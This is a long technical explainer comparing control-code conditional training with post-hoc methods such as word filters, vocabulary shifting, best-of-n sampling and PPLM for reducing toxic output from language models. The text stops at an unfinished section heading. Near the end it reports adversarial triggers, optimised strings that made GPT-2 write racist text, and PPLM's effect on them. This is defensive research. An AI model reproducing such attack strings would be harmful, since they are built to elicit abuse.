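# Control codes in training versus post-hoc interventions for reducing toxic text from language models

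## Background: two routes to a model that avoids toxic text

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a large body of existing writing. Much of that writing comes from the web, so some of the output is abusive, including insults, slurs and threats. Developers have two main ways to reduce this toxic text. They can label the training text as toxic or nontoxic, so that the model learns to distinguish the two and a user can later request nontoxic text. Researchers call these labels control codes and the method conditional training. Alternatively, developers can train on unlabelled text and correct the trained model with a post-hoc intervention, mostly while it generates text.

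Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards, but the problem persists. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 372 studies of language models and harmful content, still lists unintended toxic output among the ways these models do harm.

### Why a model repeats what it read

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A base model has one task in training, which is to predict the next token from the tokens before it. As Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, set it out, the probability of a whole text x is then a product of single steps:

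p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each position in the training text, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. To generate text, the program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

This objective treats good and bad writing the same way. If a slur follows a certain phrase in one training document out of 200, a model gets the lowest loss by giving the slur a probability of 1 in 200. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as imitation of internet text, including offensive comments.

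Toxic text can make up a small share of a training corpus. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic classifier over the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and found 4.3% of the documents toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums as sources, but at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

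*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that toxic output comes from the training data. The researchers trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter design several times on C4, a web corpus with only 0.6% toxic documents, and each time removed more of the documents that scored high for toxicity. Toxic output fell, and stricter filtering mostly reduced it further.

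The prompt matters too. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a simplified corpus that mixes two sources f, Wikipedia and Reddit. A base model has no label for the source, so its prediction is a weighted average over both:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

The second factor depends entirely on the context, and therefore on whoever writes it. A few Reddit-like sentences in the context increase the weight on Reddit and put the model into what Castillo and colleagues call a "Reddit mode". The same reasoning applies to polite and abusive registers.

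### What a toxicity score means

In most of this research, "toxic" has meant whatever Perspective API scores as toxic. Perspective is a free classification service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and a few other attributes separately.

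*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Perspective's definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, while the instructions for the people who labelled the training data required only one of them. The service also scores each text without its context, so a phrase gets the same score whether it is said between friends or to a stranger.

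That number lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Welbl and colleagues stress that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, said that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

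Hartmann and colleagues reject even that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial set of texts, half of them toxic, so a score can be read as a probability only where half of all texts are toxic. If one text in twenty is toxic, and the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic text as well as it did on the artificial set, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.11.

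Perspective, which was trained on comments written by people, is also less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2.

The service will run for only a few more weeks. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not provide support for moving to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These preserve old measurements but cannot be used to score a new model's output.

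### The standard test and its metrics

The usual test set is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from the open replica of GPT-2's training corpus. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became nearly 100,000 prompts, averaging about 12 tokens each. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. Toxic sentences are far more common in this set than on the web, so results on it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter abuse.

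For each prompt the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores them all. Two metrics summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. An invented case with three prompts and two models shows how they can come apart:

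| | Model A, highest of 25 scores | Model B, highest of 25 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Expected maximum toxicity** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Toxicity probability** | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |

Both metrics depend on the worst of 25 attempts, so they are severe. A model that wrote something toxic only once in forty attempts, independently each time, would still have a toxicity probability of about 0.47. Gehman and colleagues measured a similar probability, 0.48, for GPT-2 on nontoxic prompts, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51. On toxic prompts, the probability was 0.88 and the expected maximum was 0.75. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 they tested, scored almost exactly the same, so size alone did not solve the problem.

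Toxicity scores from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored older text with a newer version. About 10,000 of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts went from toxic to nontoxic and 232 went the other way, a net drop of 49% in toxic prompts according to Hartmann and colleagues. The ranking of models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, also changed. A newer method can therefore appear to produce less toxic text than an older one only because the classifier changed. Comparisons are reliable only when the same version of Perspective scored both methods.

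Neither metric measures the quality of the text. A model that produced only commas would presumably score very well on both. Researchers therefore also report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. The unfiltered model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 on held-out web text, which gives a perplexity of about 11. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 tokens.

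Papers use perplexity in two ways. Some run the detoxified model on ordinary human text to measure how much of its knowledge of language it has kept. Others run a separate model on the detoxified output to check whether it reads like normal prose. A small rise in perplexity does not necessarily count against a method. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a paper on steering models during generation, successful detoxification should raise perplexity somewhat because it narrows the range of texts the model can produce.

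### One target, two ways to reach it

Let a stand for the attribute "nontoxic". A base model supplies p(x), the probability of a text x in general. The developer wants p(x | a), its probability among nontoxic texts. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, connect the two through Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The probability of a text, given that it is nontoxic, is proportional to its overall probability times the probability that such a text is nontoxic. The formula uses ∝ because it omits division by p(a), the overall share of nontoxic text, which is the same for every x. An attribute classifier, such as a toxicity detector, estimates the probability that a given text is nontoxic.

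Conditional training learns the left side directly. The training text includes a code c, and the model learns p(next token | previous tokens, c) with the same loss as before. CTRL, the 1.63-billion-parameter model of Keskar and colleagues, used codes that mostly named the source of a text. In the Wikipedia and Reddit example, the code supplies the source, so the model no longer has to infer it from the prompt.

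A decoding-time method assembles the right side from parts. It leaves the base model's weights alone and brings in the classifier during generation. Since models write one token at a time, the rule has to work at each step, and *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) gives that form:

p(next token | previous tokens, a) = p(next token | previous tokens) · p(a | previous tokens and next token) / p(a | previous tokens)

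Suppose a sentence begins "My brother is", and the base model gives "kind" a probability of 0.5, "late" 0.3 and "scum" 0.2. The classifier estimates the chance of a nontoxic text at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 for the three words. Multiplying each word's probability by the classifier's estimate gives 0.475, 0.27 and 0.02. Dividing these by their sum, 0.765, gives new probabilities of 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03, so the chance of the insult falls from one in five to about one in forty.

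The classifier's scores should describe the finished text, but at this point only its beginning exists. An exact score would have to average over every possible continuation. *TRACE Back from the Future* notes that GeDi and FUDGE, two well-known methods of this type, only approximate that average.

If every estimate were perfect, the two routes would produce the same distribution of texts. Gaps between them in experiments can therefore come from estimation errors. A coded model may have learned its codes badly from too few examples, a classifier may misjudge half-written sentences, and wrong labels harm both. Practical methods also depart from Bayes' rule on purpose, through a setting for steering strength. At strength 0, the method of Dathathri and colleagues gives back the unmodified base model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) raises the classifier's factor to a power above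 1, which pushes the output further from toxicity than Bayes' rule would.

### Where the boundary runs

The two families differ in when the label is introduced. With control codes in the full sense, the labels are present while the model first learns language. A post-hoc intervention is any change that steers the output of an existing base model, whether through further training or during generation. This division still describes current practice. Castillo and colleagues criticize developers for leaving control to the final 1% of training tokens or to the moment of use, and they propose moving it to the start of training.

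Decoding-time methods differ in what they change. Guided decoding uses a classifier or a second language model to reweight the next-token probabilities, as in the example of the brother. Activation steering changes the hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally to make a prediction. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the embeddings, the numerical form in which the prompt enters the model, and leaves the weights and the decoding step unchanged. Filtering toxic documents out of the corpus belongs to neither family. It happens early, as adding control codes does, but it gives users no label to invoke.

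Some experiments combine elements of both routes. Gehman and colleagues took the finished GPT-2, marked a sample of documents as toxic or nontoxic, and trained the model further on a corpus of about 150,000 web documents. This is conditional training, but it is also post-hoc because it happens after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues tried the same kind of code from the first token of pretraining and, separately, only in later finetuning. Papers often call both methods control codes, but a poor result for codes added late is weak evidence about codes used from the beginning.

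GeDi combines the two families differently. Krause and colleagues finetuned a 345-million-parameter model with codes and used it to guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained without codes. At every step, the small model makes two predictions, one under the desired code and one under its opposite. Applying Bayes' rule to these predictions gives the classifier's factor for every candidate token at once. The large model is therefore controlled by guided decoding, but the classifier that guides it is a language model trained with codes.

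## How control codes are learned and used

In conditional training, the developer obtains a label for each piece of training text and adds it to the text as a control code c, which is a token or short string. The developer then trains the model with the ordinary next-token loss, so every prediction depends on c as well as on the earlier tokens. At generation, the user (or the developer on the user's behalf) supplies the code for the kind of text they want, and the model continues from there.

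A control code is a token in the context like any other, so the model learns its meaning the way it learns a word's, from the surrounding text. The code therefore comes to mean whatever the texts labeled with it have in common, which may not be what the developer intended. Methods differ mostly in where the labels come from and how much text each label covers.

### Codes that name a source

Labels that come with the text take the least work to obtain. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 140 GB of text and based most of its codes on the text's sources. English Wikipedia had the code "Wikipedia", novels from Project Gutenberg had "Books", and Amazon product reviews had "Reviews". Posts from 45 subreddits had codes such as "Legal" for r/legaladvice and "Horror" for r/nosleep, a forum for scary stories. The researchers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code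 at the start of each one, so that no token was far from its code.

These codes steer the model's text as intended. Given the opening "My neighbor is", CTRL wrote about a jerk next door under the code "Relationships" and about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal". Web pages in the training data were labeled with their addresses, and the model learned to use those as codes too. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

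CTRL has no code for non-abusive text, however, and choosing a source is a poor way to avoid abuse. Nearly every large source contains both civil and abusive text, and a model conditioned on the source imitates both in roughly the proportions found in its training data. The code also brings in the source's topic, format and register. Someone who wants a civil story about a family quarrel can't get it with the "Wikipedia" code, because the result would read like an encyclopedia article.

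Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that their model, CTRL, does not distinguish good associations from bad ones. They used it to estimate which source c a sentence x most likely came from, using p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c) with the same prior p(c) for every source. The forum r/science was among the three most likely sources for both "Global warming is a lie." and "Global warming is a real phenomenon." People argue in the same places, so opposite claims share a source, and insults and polite replies presumably do too.

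CTRL had one kind of code that distinguished between texts from the same source. Amazon reviews come with star ratings, and the model learned to write complaints after "Rating: 1.0" and praise after "Rating: 5.0". A toxicity code would need a similar rating for every piece of text, which web pages don't have.

### Codes from classifier scores

Korbak and colleagues produced the missing ratings with a classifier. They took 1.95 million documents (3.32 billion tokens) from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text, and split them into sentences because the classifier, Detoxify, was trained on short online comments. Detoxify, which is openly available, gave each sentence a probability of being toxic. The researchers put a "good" token before each sentence whose probability fell below a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch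 on the tagged text.

The published toxicity threshold of 0.00056 is strict. Read as a probability from Detoxify, it is nearly a thousand times lower than the usual cutoff of 0.5. Sentences were therefore labelled "good" only if the classifier gave them almost no chance of being offensive, and "bad" probably covered many sentences that few readers would object to. This keeps most abuse out of the "good" text, but the model learns less about ordinary, slightly rough prose under that code.

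The training objective is the log probability of the whole sequence, codes included:

log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

Here x¹ is the first sentence and c¹ is its code. The model thus learns both to write sentences that fit their codes and to predict which code comes next. During generation, it might well follow a rude sentence with the "bad" token and then write another sentence to match. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues started each sample with "good" and set the probability of both tokens to zero for the rest of the sample. When they gave the model a prompt, they put "good" before it.

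The whole sample then follows a single "good" token, although in training almost every sentence had its own. For a parallel task, writing Python code that follows a style guide, the researchers instead blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted the "good" tokens afterwards.

Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences without a code. This made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which they measured on samples from GPT-3, and had a negligible effect on how well it avoided unwanted content. The full procedure cut the average toxicity of the model's samples by about a factor of ten. It may not require labels on the whole corpus. They mention that Google's PaLM 2 project (2023) got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

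### What a code does to the probabilities

In the Wikipedia and Reddit example, an uncoded model's prediction was a weighted average over the two sources. The same holds for toxic and nontoxic text. Let "label" stand for the class of the segment that the model is about to write. The next token must occur in one class or the other, so its probability is the sum of the joint probabilities p(next, label | context), and the product rule splits each of them into two factors:

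p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, label) · p(label | context)

The first factor describes how people write in a toxic or nontoxic segment. The second is a guess, based on the context, about which kind of segment comes next. A code replaces that guess with a weight of 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the other, so only the chosen label's term remains in the sum.

Suppose the context implies a 0.4 probability that the text is toxic, and a particular insult has a probability of 0.6 as the next word in toxic text and 0.05 in nontoxic text. A model without control codes gives the insult a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.27. With the "nontoxic" code, the probability is 0.05. It isn't zero because some segments correctly labeled "nontoxic" contain the word, for example in a quotation or a joke.

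Now suppose the classifier labels one toxic segment in ten as nontoxic. Of every 100 segments that follow such a context, 40 are toxic, and 4 of those are labeled nontoxic. The "nontoxic" code then covers 64 segments, of which 4, or 6.25%, are toxic. The insult's probability under the code is 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.05 × 0.9375, or about 0.084.

The same error does more damage in a hostile context. If the context suggests toxic text with a probability of 0.9, then 9 of the 19 segments labelled nontoxic are in fact toxic:

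| Probability of the insult | Context suggests toxic text with probability 0.4 | Context suggests toxic text with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 0.27 | 0.545 |
| "Nontoxic" code, perfect labels | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Nontoxic" code, one toxic segment in ten mislabelled | 0.084 | 0.31 |

If the labels are perfect, the code keeps the context from influencing whether the model produces toxic or nontoxic text. Labeling errors restore some of that influence, most strongly in the contexts where protection matters most. The example also favors codes by keeping the insult's probability at 0.05 in all nontoxic text, since a hostile context would probably make the word somewhat more common even there.

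*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes a base model as a Bayesian prior, and alignment as conditioning that prior on evidence about what people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way to train chat assistants, can approximate the conditioned distribution after pretraining.

### One label per sentence or one per document

Earlier work, including CTRL, mostly attached codes to whole documents or long passages. Korbak and colleagues found that labels on sentences worked "substantially better", likely because a label on a longer text covers both toxic and harmless sentences. For example, a forum thread of ten sentences, two of them abusive, might have an average score that earns the whole thread the label "nontoxic". If all threads under that code looked like this one, a fifth of the text would be toxic, and the insult from the example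 would have a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the "nontoxic" code, more than three times the 0.05 it would have if the code covered only nontoxic sentences. Labelling the thread "toxic" doesn't help much, because that code would then include eight harmless sentences.

Document labels also become redundant as the document goes on. A model that has read half a thread can already tell whether it is abusive, so the label at the top adds little and the model has little reason to rely on it. Castillo and colleagues state this in terms of entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about something. Let Y be the next segment, C the context and F the label. Without the label, the lowest average loss a model can reach is H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the next segment given the context. With the label it is H(Y | C, F). The difference between them is the information that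 the label provides and the context does not:

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

The larger this difference, the more a model gains in training by using the label, and the more control the label gives over generated text. A two-valued label carries at most one bit, so a single label on a 20-sentence document supplies at most one bit, while labelling each sentence separately can supply up to 20. Sentence labels can also change partway through a document, so the model sees examples of a civil reply after an insult, which is the behaviour a developer wants when a user is rude.

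Castillo and colleagues took this further in MANCELLE. Its text segments carry labels from a vocabulary of 844 descriptive features, and the model reads these labels through a channel separate from the text. In training, they also spliced together pieces of different documents. After a splice, the preceding text predicts the next segment poorly, so the model has to rely more on the labels.

### Source codes return as metadata

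Source codes came back in 2025, mainly as a way to train models more efficiently. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of each web page in front of its text. Their method, MeCo, uses these codes for the first 90% of training and plain text for the last 10% (the "cooldown"). Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they left the codes out of the loss, so the model learns to use domain names but not to predict them. Including the codes in the loss had slightly hurt results in early trials.

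A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched that score with a third less data. MeCo also improved scores at the other sizes tested, with gains ranging from 0.2 points at 600 million parameters to 0.6 points at 8 billion.

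The benefit to training doesn't depend on what the names mean. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, which suggests that the names help simply by marking which documents belong together. Steering does depend on meaning, because a user has to know what to ask for. Readable names also let the user invent a source. Made-up domain names that sounded like quiz or test-preparation sites raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the same names raised the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8.

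A code that names a text's source can also change how well the model performs. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, MeCo scored 54.7 without a code, 60.9 with the name of a real trivia site in front of the question, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts. Tone and competence are correlated in the training data, so a code chosen for one also affects the other.

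Gao and colleagues also measured toxicity by scoring 4,096 unprompted samples from each model with Detoxify. With English Wikipedia's domain name in front, MeCo's text was several times less toxic than the ordinary model's text with no code. The same prefix also made the ordinary model's text less toxic, because that model had seen Wikipedia's name in training too, but the effect was smaller. Wikipedia supplied about 0.26% of the documents in the corpus, so a model can learn a usable code from a small share of its training documents.

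This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model given the Wikipedia code and no prompt isn't held to any subject and will tend to write encyclopedia articles, which contain few insults. The experiment confirms that the code for a clean source yields clean text, but it doesn't show that the code would keep a heated dialogue civil without turning it into another kind of text, which is what a toxicity code is supposed to do.

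### Which labels help, and where to put them

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of metadata in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each document began with its full web address, a score for educational quality, or a label for topic and format drawn from 576 combinations. Only the web address made training faster. With it, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the results an ordinary model reached on nine tests after 100 billion. The researchers also trained a MeCo model but could not reproduce its gain, and they suspect that differences in the data, the models and the evaluation software explain why. Web addresses therefore seem to help, but how much depends on the set-up.

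For steering, the topic and format labels did better. Fan and colleagues strengthened the effect of a code by comparing the model's predictions with and without it:

p(next) ∝ p(next | context) · [p(next | context, c) / p(next | context)]^γ

As in GeDi, Bayes' rule turns the ratio in brackets into a classifier's factor, but here a single coded model supplies both the base probabilities and the classifier. The exponent γ sets the steering strength. At 0 the code has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and above 1 its effect is stronger than in the training data. In the earlier example with perfect labels, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 would lower the insult's probability from 0.05 to about 0.02. This method requires a second prediction for every token.

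GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. With γ at 1.5, the model trained on topic and format labels averaged 9.07 with a label and 8.01 without one. The same label made almost no difference to an ordinary model, which averaged 7.66 with it and 7.75 without. Quality scores were less dependable as control codes. On 50 history prompts, the ordinary model steered with "Quality Score: 5" got 7.04, while the model trained on such scores got 6.45. This matters for toxicity because a toxicity rating is also a judgment on a single scale rather than a description of the subject.

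Too much steering produces nonsense. With a control code for fashion blogs and γ set to 2, the model completed a sentence by giving "his taste in makeup" as the reason Julius Caesar was assassinated.

Quality scores and topic labels had failed to speed up training, but this turned out to depend on how finely they divided the documents. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the three quality grades with two-digit scores and the 576 combinations with free descriptions written by a language model. It also tested putting each label after the document instead of before it. The table shows average scores over nine tests, on which an ordinary model averaged 46.7.

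| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three grades | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

These differences are all within about one point, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. Still, both kinds of label helped at the front only in their finer version. Their benefits did not add up. A model trained with both web addresses and two-digit quality scores learned faster at first but ended level with an ordinary model.

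A label at the end of a document comes too late to help the model predict the text, so the model learns to predict the label from the text, as a classifier does. This teaches it p(label | text), whereas a label at the front teaches it p(text | label). Only a label at the front gives the user a code to invoke directly. A label at the end can still improve training, but the results with two-digit scores suggest that learning to predict labels can interfere with learning other things. The model predicted these scores very accurately, yet its internal states held less information about a document's topic than those of the model with three grades.

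Labels in this research can be finer because they apply to shorter pieces of text, as in Korbak and colleagues' work, or because they have more possible values, as in *Beyond URLs*. A "good" or "bad" token on every sentence is as fine as possible in the first sense without labelling individual words, but it has only two possible values. Nothing in the metadata results suggests that such a token would make training faster. That doesn't count against using it for control, since the 576 topic and format combinations steered the model well without speeding up training.

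### When nobody supplies a code

A model trained only on text with control codes does badly without one. Gao and colleagues trained a model with domain names on every document, and its average score without a code was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Its CommonsenseQA score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2. Including some uncoded text in training fixes this. Fan's group left the code empty for a random 10% of documents throughout training. Gao and colleagues compared that mixture, which averaged 56.4, with their cooldown, which puts the uncoded text at the end of training and averaged 56.7. Extending the cooldown to 20% of training made little difference, and at 30% the average fell to 56.2.

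These remedies restore the model's general ability, but they don't make its default output clean. If the uncoded training text contains the usual share of abuse, the model again learns the full sum over labels when no code is given. The probability of the insult in the example then returns to 0.27, so the protection works only when someone supplies the code. In principle, a developer could use only nontoxic text for the uncoded part, which would amount to filtering a small share of the corpus.

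Codes may also make a model worse at inferring from a short prompt what kind of text it has been given. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages. Five choices between two sets of grammatical rules determined how each sequence was built, and a code could reveal the first choice, the first three or all five. Half of the training sequences carried the code. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sequence, without a code, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically.

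Given a 5-token prompt, a model trained without codes succeeded 81% of the time, a model trained with codes for three choices succeeded 7% of the time, and one trained with codes for all five never succeeded. The gap disappeared with 25-token prompts, where the success rates were 82%, 88% and 83%, respectively. The sum over labels explains this pattern. Models that often received the label in training had become worse at estimating p(label | context) themselves, and small classifiers trained on their hidden states could recover the rules from five tokens hardly better than chance. Longer prompts compensated because they contained enough evidence about the rules.

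Results on real text show a similar but much weaker effect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses was no better than an ordinary one on questions alone (46.9 against 46.7), but gained about a point when the prompt included five worked examples. The artificial-language case most relevant to a toxicity code is the one where the code revealed a single two-way choice. That model succeeded 80% of the time after 5 tokens, almost the same as the model trained without codes, although its results varied much more from run to run. A single "good" or "bad" label therefore probably leaves this ability largely intact.

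## How post-hoc interventions steer a finished model

A control code works only if the training text contained it. A base model is trained without these codes, so a developer who wants civil text from it has to define toxicity separately, with a list of words, a classifier or a second language model.

### Word lists and rejected samples

The simplest intervention is a word filter. Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from generating any word on a public list of profanity and slurs by setting each word's probability to zero. This lowered the model's toxicity probability on nontoxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, since a sentence can be abusive without swear words.

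A filter that blocks an insult can leave much of the toxicity in place, as the toy example used for control codes shows. In that example, the context was toxic with a probability of 0.4, and the insult had a probability of 0.6 in toxic text, 0.05 in nontoxic text and 0.27 overall. If a filter blocks the insult, the model has to choose a different word. The other words have a total probability of 0.4 in toxic text, 0.95 in nontoxic text and 0.73 overall, so the chance that the text is toxic falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.73, or 22%. More than half of the toxicity therefore remains, expressed through different words. The filter also blocks the insult in quotations and jokes, where the word would do no harm.

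Vocabulary shifting is a softer form of the same idea. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. Adding a number b to a token's logit therefore multiplies its unnormalized probability by e^b. Gehman and colleagues used labelled documents to learn how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary is associated with toxic or nontoxic text. They then added three times this association to the logits, which reduced the toxicity probability to 0.39. Each token's adjustment is the same in every context, so the word "shoot" gets the same penalty in a threat as in a basketball report.

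A developer can also choose among finished texts without changing how the model generates them. The program generates several samples, a classifier scores them, and the user sees only the least toxic one. If each sample independently has a 0.4 chance of being toxic, all ten samples will be toxic about once in 10,000 batches. In a hostile context, where the chance is 0.9, all ten will be toxic 35% of the time. These figures assume a perfect classifier. A real one sometimes gives an abusive text the best score, and a larger batch creates more opportunities for that mistake.

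### PPLM, step by step

Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to steer a model's text while the model was generating it. Their method, PPLM, modifies the hidden states of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2. At every layer, a transformer stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. Earlier text can influence later predictions only through these keys and values, so changing them changes how the model continues without altering the words already written.

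The classifier is tiny. It has a single layer with about a thousand weights per attribute, and its input is the average of the model's final hidden states over the text. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues trained it on online comments from a public competition in detecting toxicity. PPLM then goes through these steps for every token it generates:

1. The model reads the text so far and predicts the next token as usual. The program feeds a probability-weighted average of the candidate tokens back into the model, so that the classifier can score the text as if it were one token longer.
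2. The program works backwards from the classifier's score to the stored keys and values and computes the gradient. This is the direction in which a small change to them would most quickly raise the probability of nontoxic text.
3. The program moves the keys and values a small step in that direction. It repeats the scoring, the gradient and the step, usually for 3 to 10 rounds in all.
4. The model predicts the next token again, this time from the changed keys and values.
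5. The program mixes the new prediction with the original one and samples a token from the result.

Let H stand for the stored keys and values, ΔH for the accumulated change, which starts at zero, and a for the attribute "nontoxic". Each round applies the update

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH, ‖ ‖ is its length, and the step size α sets the steering strength. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues set γ to 1, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has the same size. They used ten rounds with α at 0.02.

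If the program followed only the classifier's gradient, it would soon find hidden states that satisfy the classifier but produce nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards against this. Each update also includes the gradient of a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the modified and original predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The mixing in the last step is the other safeguard. If p is the original prediction and p̃ the modified one, the program samples from

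p_final ∝ p̃^g · p^(1−g)

with g between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the updates had lowered the insult in the toy example from 0.27 to 0.05. With g at 0.9, the value used for detoxification, mixing would bring it back up to 0.06. The safeguards have limits. When the researchers steered GPT-2 towards science with α at 0.1, ten times the usual setting for topics, it wrote the word "experiment" over and over.

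Dathathri and colleagues also measured how much the changed hidden states add to simply choosing the best of ten samples. Human raters judged whether texts matched a requested topic or sentiment:

| Method | On the requested topic | With the requested sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-2, best samples chosen | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| PPLM, best samples chosen | 51.7% | 73.7% |

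Choosing among samples did little to control topic because GPT-2 rarely wrote about the requested topic. It worked much better for sentiment, which the model often got right unaided. It should usually work well for avoiding toxicity too, since most of what a base model writes is harmless, but it should work less well after a hostile prompt, when harmless samples are rarer.

The detoxification test used PPLM without selecting among samples. Four volunteers marked texts as toxic or not. Some texts began with the name of a group of people, and others with an adversarial trigger, a nonsensical string of words that an optimisation program built to make GPT-2 write racist text.

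| Beginning of the text | Toxic without PPLM | Toxic with PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | below 0.001 |

The effect on the triggers is far too large to be chance. For the ordinary prompts, toxicity fell in two cases and rose in one, and none of these changes is statistically significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. Across all three, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 in 150 to 10. The test is too small to show whether PPLM helps with ordinary prompts of this kind. The trigger result may also overstate PPLM's effect, because the optimisation program had fitted the triggers to the unmodified GPT-2. Any sizeable change to the hidden states might have disrupted them, and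 the researchers did not test a random change for comparison.

### Adding a fixed vector

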